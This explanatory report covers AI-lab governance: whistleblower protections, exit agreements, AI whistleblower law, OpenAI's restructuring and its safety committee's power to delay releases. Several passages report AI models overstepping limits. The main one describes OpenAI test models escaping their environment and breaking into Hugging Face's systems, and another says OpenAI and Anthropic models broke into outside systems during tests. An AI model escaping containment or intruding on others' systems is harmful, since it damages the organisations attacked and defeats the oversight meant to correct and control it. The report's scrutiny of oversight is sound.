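The power to restrain executives is also very unevenly spread among AI workers. Data workers in Nairobi reviewed violent material for ChatGPT through a contractor for less than $2 an hour, and some said the work caused them lasting psychological harm. In 2023, 150 people who had done outsourced work on ChatGPT, TikTok and Facebook voted to form a union. Their complaints were at least as serious as those of OpenAI's researchers, but the contractor could replace them, and no rival lab was offering them jobs.

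## What happens to individual employees who warn

When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, the company could not have punished them without wrecking itself. A single engineer who thinks a model is unsafe has no such protection. If she resigns, the company can release the model without her. If she stays and keeps objecting, her manager can give her duller work or find a reason to dismiss her.

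Suppose an employee puts a value V on the company changing course, her warning raises the chance of that by Δ, and she expects to lose C by speaking. It makes sense for her to warn if Δ × V is greater than C. In a mass protest the group's Δ is large and each member's C is small, and for a lone dissenter it is usually the other way round. A confidentiality agreement lowers Δ further by stopping her from sharing evidence, since people are less likely to believe a warning without it. A non-disparagement agreement, in which she promises not to criticise the company, raises C. Whistleblower laws lower C if they work, and give her somebody to show the evidence to.

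### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a forum post Adam Scholl co-wrote, quotes the main clauses. Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. Those who signed also had to keep the terms secret for ever.

Once OpenAI began to pay staff partly in equity, in 2019, it could threaten to take that equity away. People who did not sign within 60 days stood to lose their vested equity, which they had already earned by staying long enough. Companies often offer extra severance pay in return for a promise like this, so an employee who refuses loses only the extra pay.

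Vox obtained the documents and found that OpenAI had given some people seven days to decide. When one former employee declined and hired a lawyer, the company told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers, which would have left him with equity he had almost no way to sell.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He wrote on the forum LessWrong, in a thread started by the user simeon_c, that the equity he gave up was about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates put it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports people who report problems at AI companies. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining, so he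 could criticise OpenAI but not reveal what he had seen there.

A few other former employees were free of the agreement, including Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, either because they had refused it or because OpenAI had never offered it to them. But Kokotajlo was the one who said publicly what refusing would cost. Kelsey Piper of Vox then exposed the terms on 17 May. In a passage Willison quotes, she wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, which explains how it stayed hidden for years. Outsiders could easily have taken the silence of several hundred former employees to mean that they had little to complain about.

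Altman posted the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have. Within days, Vox had published documents signed by executives, as Gizmodo reported. Jason Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign or lose the equity, and Brad Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman himself had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity. Those papers let OpenAI cancel vested equity and choose who could sell in a tender offer.

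Altman's signature shows that he approved the power in writing, though it doesn't prove he had read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so some of OpenAI's leaders knew before the press did. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, even if true, did not address the threat to make the equity unsellable.

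On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A provision is mutual if the company has also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people who negotiated their exits seem most likely to have one, and they may also know the most.

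*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. In the comments, one former employee suggested a reason so few had done so. OpenAI's email had ended the promise not to criticise the company, but apparently not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so this person asked human resources for permission to mention the release.

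It is unclear how many people the threat silenced. One commenter, who had signed and later worked at METR, said it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity, and that financial penalties had not affected their decisions. They thought three other things did more to discourage criticism: confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over people's careers and colleagues, and researchers' wish to look neutral. This is one person's view, but it suggests that most of the pressure may have remained after OpenAI withdrew the clauses in 2024.

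Former staff seem less afraid of losing equity now. In July 2026 Andrew Ho left OpenAI and posted within a day that the leading labs were overvalued. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ho held about $700,000 of shares he could not sell until after the company's stock market listing. He was free to speak against his financial interest, but most people in his position have a good reason not to.

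### Similar terms at other companies

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, but their company also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Neel Nanda, who worked there for six months in 2022, confirmed signing one in return for a cash payment. He wrote that there was "nothing shady" about the payment, and that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely. Anthropic released him when he asked.

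In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. McCandlish said Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June. McCandlish added that the company would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns and would let anyone say they had signed one, but would still honour mutual agreements. A reply disputed that the old secrecy terms had been ambiguous, saying they had clearly forbidden people to mention the agreement. Anthropic's terms did much less harm than OpenAI's because nobody stood to lose what they had earned. But they could still mislead outsiders in the same way, and the company began removing them only after OpenAI's had become a scandal.

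Meta has gone further and enforced such an agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical book about the company. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, a British member of Parliament said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order Meta had obtained against her. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. A researcher leaving Meta's AI division would have reason to consider her case, even though it is not about AI safety.

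AIWI reports that by January 2026 only Anthropic had full marks from the institute for stating explicitly that no such agreement could stop staff from reporting safety concerns. OpenAI and Google scored seven out of ten. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organised the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published on 4 June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Nanda, by then at DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name, and he was apparently still under his agreement with Anthropic.

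The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
- to give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets
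- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request was the most radical, because it would have let an employee decide that the company's own process had failed and then break confidentiality. The signatories wanted this because ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

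Platformer criticized the letter because it gave few details of the alleged recklessness. That was a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, but the signatories' complaint was that they could not legally give those details.

OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement clauses, which met much of the first request. In response to the letter, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. She also pointed to an anonymous hotline, open since that spring, and to the new Safety and Security Committee. Neither was the independent channel the signatories had asked for, and OpenAI did not accept the fourth request. Google did not respond to journalists.

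### Reporting inside the company

In October 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation and states that employees may report concerns to government agencies. It expanded the policy in January 2026, and AIWI says no other major AI company had published its full policy by then. Anthropic had released some details of its policy and promised to publish the rest.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored AI companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored between 4.7 and 4.9 overall, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. OpenAI scored ten for making its policy easy to find but three for the range of people it protected, while Anthropic scored zero for making its policy easy to find and ten for the range of people.

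Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. The company can dismiss most of its staff at any time, and anyone dismissed would lose future equity. AIWI adds that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, so an employee who follows the policy exactly could still depend on the goodwill of the people she is complaining about.

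Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI has said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Whatever the reason for his firing, a reprimand for writing to the directors would discourage other employees from warning them.

Some companies have resisted outside pressure to publish their policies. When AIWI campaigned for publication, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which does not name the company.

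### The law in late 2026

American companies may not stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Fortune (2023) reported that by April 2023 the SEC had brought 17 enforcement actions over agreements that broke this rule. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements also broke the rule. Nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted.

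The rule helps only if the problem is a securities matter, and an unsafe model usually isn't one unless the company has misled investors. The rule may become more useful as AI companies go public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic will have to describe their risks in the prospectuses for their share sales. An employee who knows that such a description is false could report it as a securities matter.

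Other laws, and one bill, deal with AI or with public danger more directly.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53; a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague able to investigate | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees |
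| New York's general whistleblower law (the RAISE Act has no section of its own) | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Breaches of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, normally after trying to alert the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors, shareholders and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Interim relief and compensation under national law |
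| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law; security vulnerabilities; failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | The employer, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. This matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

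Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their report. They must inform their directors and officers about the reports at least once a quarter, but may not share a report with any director or officer accused in it. This gives directors a source of information that the chief executive does not control. OpenAI's directors had no such source in 2023, when they learned only by chance of the unreviewed release in India.

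That release also shows a gap in the law, because it broke no statute and posed no great danger. SB 53 would protect an employee who reported a similar release today only if the release broke the law's own rules. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a review promised in the framework could count. If the company hadn't promised the review, or had revised the framework first, she would have to show good reason to believe there was a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Few employees could show that one skipped test posed such a risk, even if skipping tests would eventually lead to a disaster.

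SB 53 also leaves out most of the workforce, including contractors and engineers with no safety duties. California's older whistleblower law covers those employees, but only when they report breaches of law. Before passing New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, legislators removed its employee protections. But New York's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53 in one respect, since it protects any employee who reports a substantial danger and has no 50-casualty threshold.

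The European rules also narrow the gap by requiring companies whose models pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, which makes dangerous conduct more likely to be a breach that staff can report. METR explains that these duties apply to any company that trained a model with at least 10^25 operations and deployed it in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed a code of practice for meeting them, which lists yearly reminders to staff about whistleblower policy as one sign of a healthy culture. It is less clear how much a European directive would help a researcher fired in San Francisco.

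The federal bill would close most of the gap in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would override restrictive agreements and let whistleblowers go to federal court even if their contracts require private arbitration. AIWI's 2026 case study describes it as still moving through Congress. If it does not pass before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

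### Leaving and speaking from inside

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on how to train models, most of it at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate in the face of competitive pressure, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

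Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its equity vests after six. He said he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Unlike Kokotajlo, he lost equity he had not yet earned, under ordinary terms that applied whether or not he spoke. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticising. But readers could see that he had given up a great deal of money, which probably helped his post reach more than 115 million views.

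Coxon had no misconduct to reveal. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would do so under pressure. An investigator would have had little evidence to examine, and Coxon had had only four months to get to know the company.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that there was still no plan for aligning superintelligence and no clear sign that one was coming. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, Nolan reports.

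If nobody inside Anthropic had responded, Coxon could have looked like a disgruntled junior employee. Hubinger's agreement made that much harder to believe, because he runs the work that Coxon called inadequate. Hubinger can also continue that work and correct himself or his employer later, whereas Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic stopped when he left. But Hubinger depends on Anthropic for his job and access to its models. Readers cannot know what he chose to leave out, and they would have had less reason to notice him if Coxon had not resigned first.

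SB 53 would probably have protected neither of them. Coxon trained models rather than managing their risks. Hubinger's role probably qualifies, but he was addressing the public, and SB 53 protects only reports to the authorities or within the company. Both men were also describing a general danger from the whole industry, which is hard to present as "specific and substantial". Hubinger could speak because Anthropic tolerated it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) still described him as leading safety work there in October. Staff at a less tolerant company would take a bigger risk, as the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers that month suggests, although OpenAI gave a different reason.

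Within days of Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators deeper access. Coxon may have added to the pressure, but there were other sources. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs had asked for ways to slow automated AI development. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

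### The employers' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons for keeping many things secret. A competitor could copy a training method from one leaked document, and an attacker could use a detailed account of a model's weaknesses. Colleagues may also be less frank in meetings if they expect newspapers to quote them. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly endorsed one such bill, SB 53, before it passed.

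These arguments support confidentiality agreements much more strongly than non-disparagement agreements. An employee can say that her company is reckless without revealing how it trains its models. If what she says is false and damaging, the company can already sue her for defamation. A non-disparagement agreement also lets the company stop her from saying things that are true or are simply her opinion.

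Employers can answer that even a false accusation harms them, because a company often cannot reply without disclosing private facts about a former employee, and lawsuits are slow. They can also say, as Meta does, that people sign these agreements freely. That is reasonable when someone accepts extra money after taking advice, as long as the agreement isn't secret. It does not excuse OpenAI's terms, which required people to sign to keep pay they had already earned.

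Trade secrets are a harder problem, since the evidence for a safety concern is often a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly solves this by letting people disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law. But the exception does not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, and the official needs enough technical knowledge to judge the evidence.

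Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest another way to protect both the secret and the dissenter. A company would record each major decision, including who challenged it and what happened to the challenge. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary without the challengers' names. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection dissenters need with the protection at Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it.

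The former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR favoured a smaller step. A company would mark certain public promises, such as a commitment to pause development at a given level of capability, and let its staff attach public, anonymous corrections to them. One person with a grudge could abuse this, and a company could refuse to mark the promises it expected to break. But readers would learn whether staff believed a promise without anyone having to resign or publish a secret.

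## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the power to stop a release

An employee who thinks a model is unsafe needs her warning to reach someone who can stop its release. At OpenAI, that power now belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can stop a release even if Altman wants to go ahead.

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members, and at first it could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee also gained the authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge. Three months later, OpenAI announced a plan that would have taken away most of the nonprofit's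 control over the business.

### How the nonprofit kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC but no longer control it, and would mainly give money away. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that OpenAI's nonprofit structure had made it difficult to raise capital and to pay employees in equity.

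Former OpenAI employees, academics and campaigners asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, also opposed it. They argued that the charity existed to keep the technology under control, and that a large endowment was a poor substitute for that control.

In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. It still disputed its critics' legal case, writing to California's attorney general later that month that many of the legal arguments in a petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts" (OpenAI, 2025).

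The attorneys general probably influenced OpenAI more than the campaigners did, because only they could realistically have stopped the restructuring. But the campaigners gave the attorneys general legal arguments and some evidence that the public cared. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised version of the restructuring after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions.

### Who appoints the directors

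When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held a 26% stake in the new PBC, and that stake was worth about $130 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that if all the money bought new shares, the stake has shrunk to about 22% and is worth around $190 billion.

The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N shares, so it does not depend on the size of this stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still control the PBC's board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them. The memorandum uses "sole" only for appointments,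 so other shareholders might also be able to remove a director, but the Foundation would choose the replacement. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue other shares that carry votes on directors.

The weakness in the Foundation's supervision of the company is that the two boards are nearly the same. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they are largely supervising themselves.

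Many of them also have business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are also customers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held equity in Cerebras. None of this proves that a director has put money before the mission. But a majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, and the PBC's own board decides who qualifies.

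Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only directors who sit on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. The agreement bars the SSC's chair from the PBC's board but lets him attend all its meetings. Christiano is a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under human control, and later advised the US government on AI safety. He joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

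Christiano's appointment met a condition reported in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which gave the Foundation a year to have two directors who were not on the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* complains that he arrived only about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over safety. That is an odd objection, since OpenAI kept its promise on time, and Christiano is better qualified to judge a dangerous model than most of his colleagues. The critics' stronger objection is that he and Kolter have two votes out of eleven.

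Kolter and Christiano may be a minority on the SSC as well. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel. The members named in 2024 besides Kolter were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who all sit on both boards. If those three still serve, Kolter and Christiano are two of five members.

### How OpenAI decides to release a model

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that the language in its own safety rules was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026).

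Those rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025. A release like this one goes through three steps:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. If a rule is ambiguous, its members are the first who have to decide what it requires.
2. Altman, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation. He can therefore approve a model that the group thinks needs more work.
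3. The SSC oversees the decision. It can require more safeguards or halt the release, even if the model is within the framework's risk thresholds.

The third step matters most when the rules are unclear. Executives who want to launch a model have a reason to read an ambiguous rule in a way that allows the launch. The SSC does not have to accept their reading, because it can ask for more than the rules require. OpenAI has not said whether the committee considered the objection to GPT-5.3-Codex.

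The committee's role in the release of GPT-6 Astra is just as unclear. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. It delayed parts of Astra's training and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model later that month.

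OpenAI was evidently willing to accept a delay, but *Path to Astra* attributes the decisions only to "we" and does not mention the SSC, so readers cannot tell whether the committee demanded the delay, approved it, or heard about it afterwards.

The framework was also out of date. OpenAI had not specified safeguards for models at the Critical level, and had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical without making the update. The company had started rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was therefore choosing safeguards for its most capable model while the launch waited on them, which a framework is supposed to prevent.

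In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and European Union requirements. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the first. The new framework mostly covers models that people outside the company can use, and it leaves out the promise to stop development when a model reaches a Critical level. Breaking it can cost OpenAI up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. If the law applies only to this narrower document, an employee who reports a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* might find that the company has broken no legal duty and that she has less protection than she expected.

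### Who informs the committee

The SSC depends on OpenAI's managers for most of its information. Under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations of major releases. Kolter also receives everything the PBC's board regularly receives, and any extra safety information the board gets.

This would have helped in 2023 only if management had told a board member about the unreviewed release in India. Altman left it out of his briefings, and someone with the right to read the board's papers cannot see what is missing from them. The agreement with California does not expressly entitle Kolter to information that management has kept from the PBC's directors. The committee's general power to review safety practices may cover such information, as may the contract between the Foundation and the PBC, which OpenAI has not published.

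The members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff helps them oversee the company. The Foundation hired its first full-time employees in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. When asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Overseeing safety doesn't require doing research, but the members still need somebody to read test results and interview engineers.

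The Foundation could give the SSC its own staff without anyone's permission. The PBC must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. If the SSC has no staff of its own, either its members have not asked for any or their fellow directors have not insisted that the PBC provide them.

### Has the committee ever stopped anything?

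Kolter answered this under oath at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had also asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which had delayed the model too, and that nobody had pushed back.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for powers like this one. They write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". They ask a company to name the person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, publish a number that outsiders can check, and show that somebody has used the stop or tested it under independent observation.

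| What the test asks for | What OpenAI has disclosed | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named decision owner | Altman or someone he designates | Who decided on each model |
| A date | Power to delay releases since September 2024; agreement with California in October 2025 | The dates of the two delays |
| A number | Two formal requests, and "many" informal delays | How long they lasted and what changed |
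| A stop that someone has used or tested | Kolter's testimony that the company accepted the delays | A halt that executives opposed, or an observed test |

Rosenbacke and colleagues think that the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better indicator of control than the number of stops. OpenAI does better on this test than a sceptic might expect, and the informal delays may be the best evidence that the committee has some influence. The committee rarely needs to order anything if a question from Kolter is enough to make a team run another test.

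But the company accepted all of these delays. An executive who agrees to wait two weeks for more data has not shown that he would accept an indefinite halt to a product that competitors are about to match. Kolter also gave no model names or reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee caught serious problems or asked for missing paperwork.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. One team noticed odd behaviour in May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. OpenAI's technical report acknowledged that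 the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI has described only the SSC's role after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the company's review and getting regular briefings on the new controls. The company has not disclosed whether the committee knew about any of the earlier signs.

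It seems more likely that the committee did not know, because the engineers who saw the signs did not understand how serious they were and may not have told anyone senior. In that case, the committee had the same problem as the directors in 2023. If it did know, it failed to use its power when it was most needed.

The incident also happened in a part of OpenAI's work that the committee watches less closely. The SSC is best known for its power to halt a release, but these models were in internal testing, and one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The SSC oversees development as well as deployment, so it could presumably have ordered the tests to stop. But its members are part-time directors who get briefings before major launches, and they are unlikely to hear about a problem in testing when no launch is planned.

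The investigations so far have not established what the directors knew. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the models had behaved, but neither had the job of finding out what the directors knew. Forlini (2026) covered their findings together with OpenAI's in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The committee oversaw OpenAI's own review, though an outsider would have wanted to examine the committee's oversight as well. California's attorney general is also investigating the incident and can ask for records that OpenAI has not published.

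OpenAI also lost some of the people who might have warned the committee. Its head of safety systems announced days before the break-in that he was leaving. The company also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) dates the dissolution after the break-in, while the *OpenAI Report Card* dates it just before. Spreading the work across the company could make more people responsible for safety, but it leaves the SSC without an obvious team to consult.

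### What if executives or staff refused?

If the SSC halted a model and Altman released it anyway, the PBC would be breaking its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could replace the PBC's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman. California's attorney general could also ask a court in San Francisco to enforce the agreement.

Replacing the directors would be difficult. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, six of its eleven directors would have to vote for it, so Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four colleagues who also sit on the board they wanted to replace. In 2023, four of six directors were enough to dismiss Altman. The court might well be more useful, since a judge can order a company not to release a product while the parties argue about the contract.

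Employees can still resign after the restructuring, and neither a judge nor an attorney general can stop them. But a walkout is less of a threat to a halted release than to a dismissal. When the directors fired Altman, they needed hundreds of people to keep working for someone else. A halt only requires that nobody launch the model, and engineers who have resigned can't launch it. Anyone who wanted to defy the committee would have to stay and take part in breaking a legal agreement.

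A threat by staff to leave could still sway the committee, as it swayed the old board, by making the directors fear for what would remain of the company. Such a threat is less likely over a short delay, since few researchers would give up their jobs and equity because a model came out a month late, and some would probably agree with the committee. The committee would find it much harder to sustain an indefinite halt to OpenAI's main model shortly before the company sells shares to the public. Staff could lose a lot of money, competitors would try to hire them, and most of the Foundation's directors would also be responsible for the share sale.

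### The verdict after a year

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's 20 commitments shortly before Christiano's appointment:

| Rating | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation holds the Class N shares; the SSC has used its power |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's approval right, in a contract OpenAI has not published |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
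| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Committees of independent directors; a second nonprofit-only director; the first annual report |

Having so many "presumed" ratings is itself a problem, because outsiders have to take so much on trust. The three doubtful commitments are also among the most important. The mission-only rule applies to safety and security matters, but Bracy notes that OpenAI's charter does not define what those are. A Pentagon contract could count as a safety matter or as ordinary business, and OpenAI has not said whether the SSC reviewed the one it signed in February 2026.

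The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher. It credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirements on nonprofit control "but not the intent", and accuses the company of removing safety from its mission. OpenAI did drop the word from its wording of the mission, but Not For Private Gain found no announced change to the mission itself since the restructuring and rated OpenAI's promise about the mission as kept.

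Some legal scholars are more positive about the terms. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that they offer stronger protection than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly making grants. Bartlett told Route Fifty that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan.

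The critics and the scholars disagree less than it seems, because they often compare the 2025 terms with different earlier arrangements. The terms are clearly better than the December 2024 plan but weaker in some ways than the 2023 structure, under which the nonprofit's board governed the business directly and the company capped investors' returns. Aprill shares the critics' worry about directors who sit on both boards, and said that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

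California now requires OpenAI's directors to notify the attorney general before they make any material change to the SSC's power to delay a release, a safeguard that was missing in 2023. OpenAI (2025) had told governments in February 2025 that the SSC had this power, but the directors could then have removed it whenever they liked. OpenAI expects to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

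### How OpenAI compares with other companies

Most AI companies have promised less than this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

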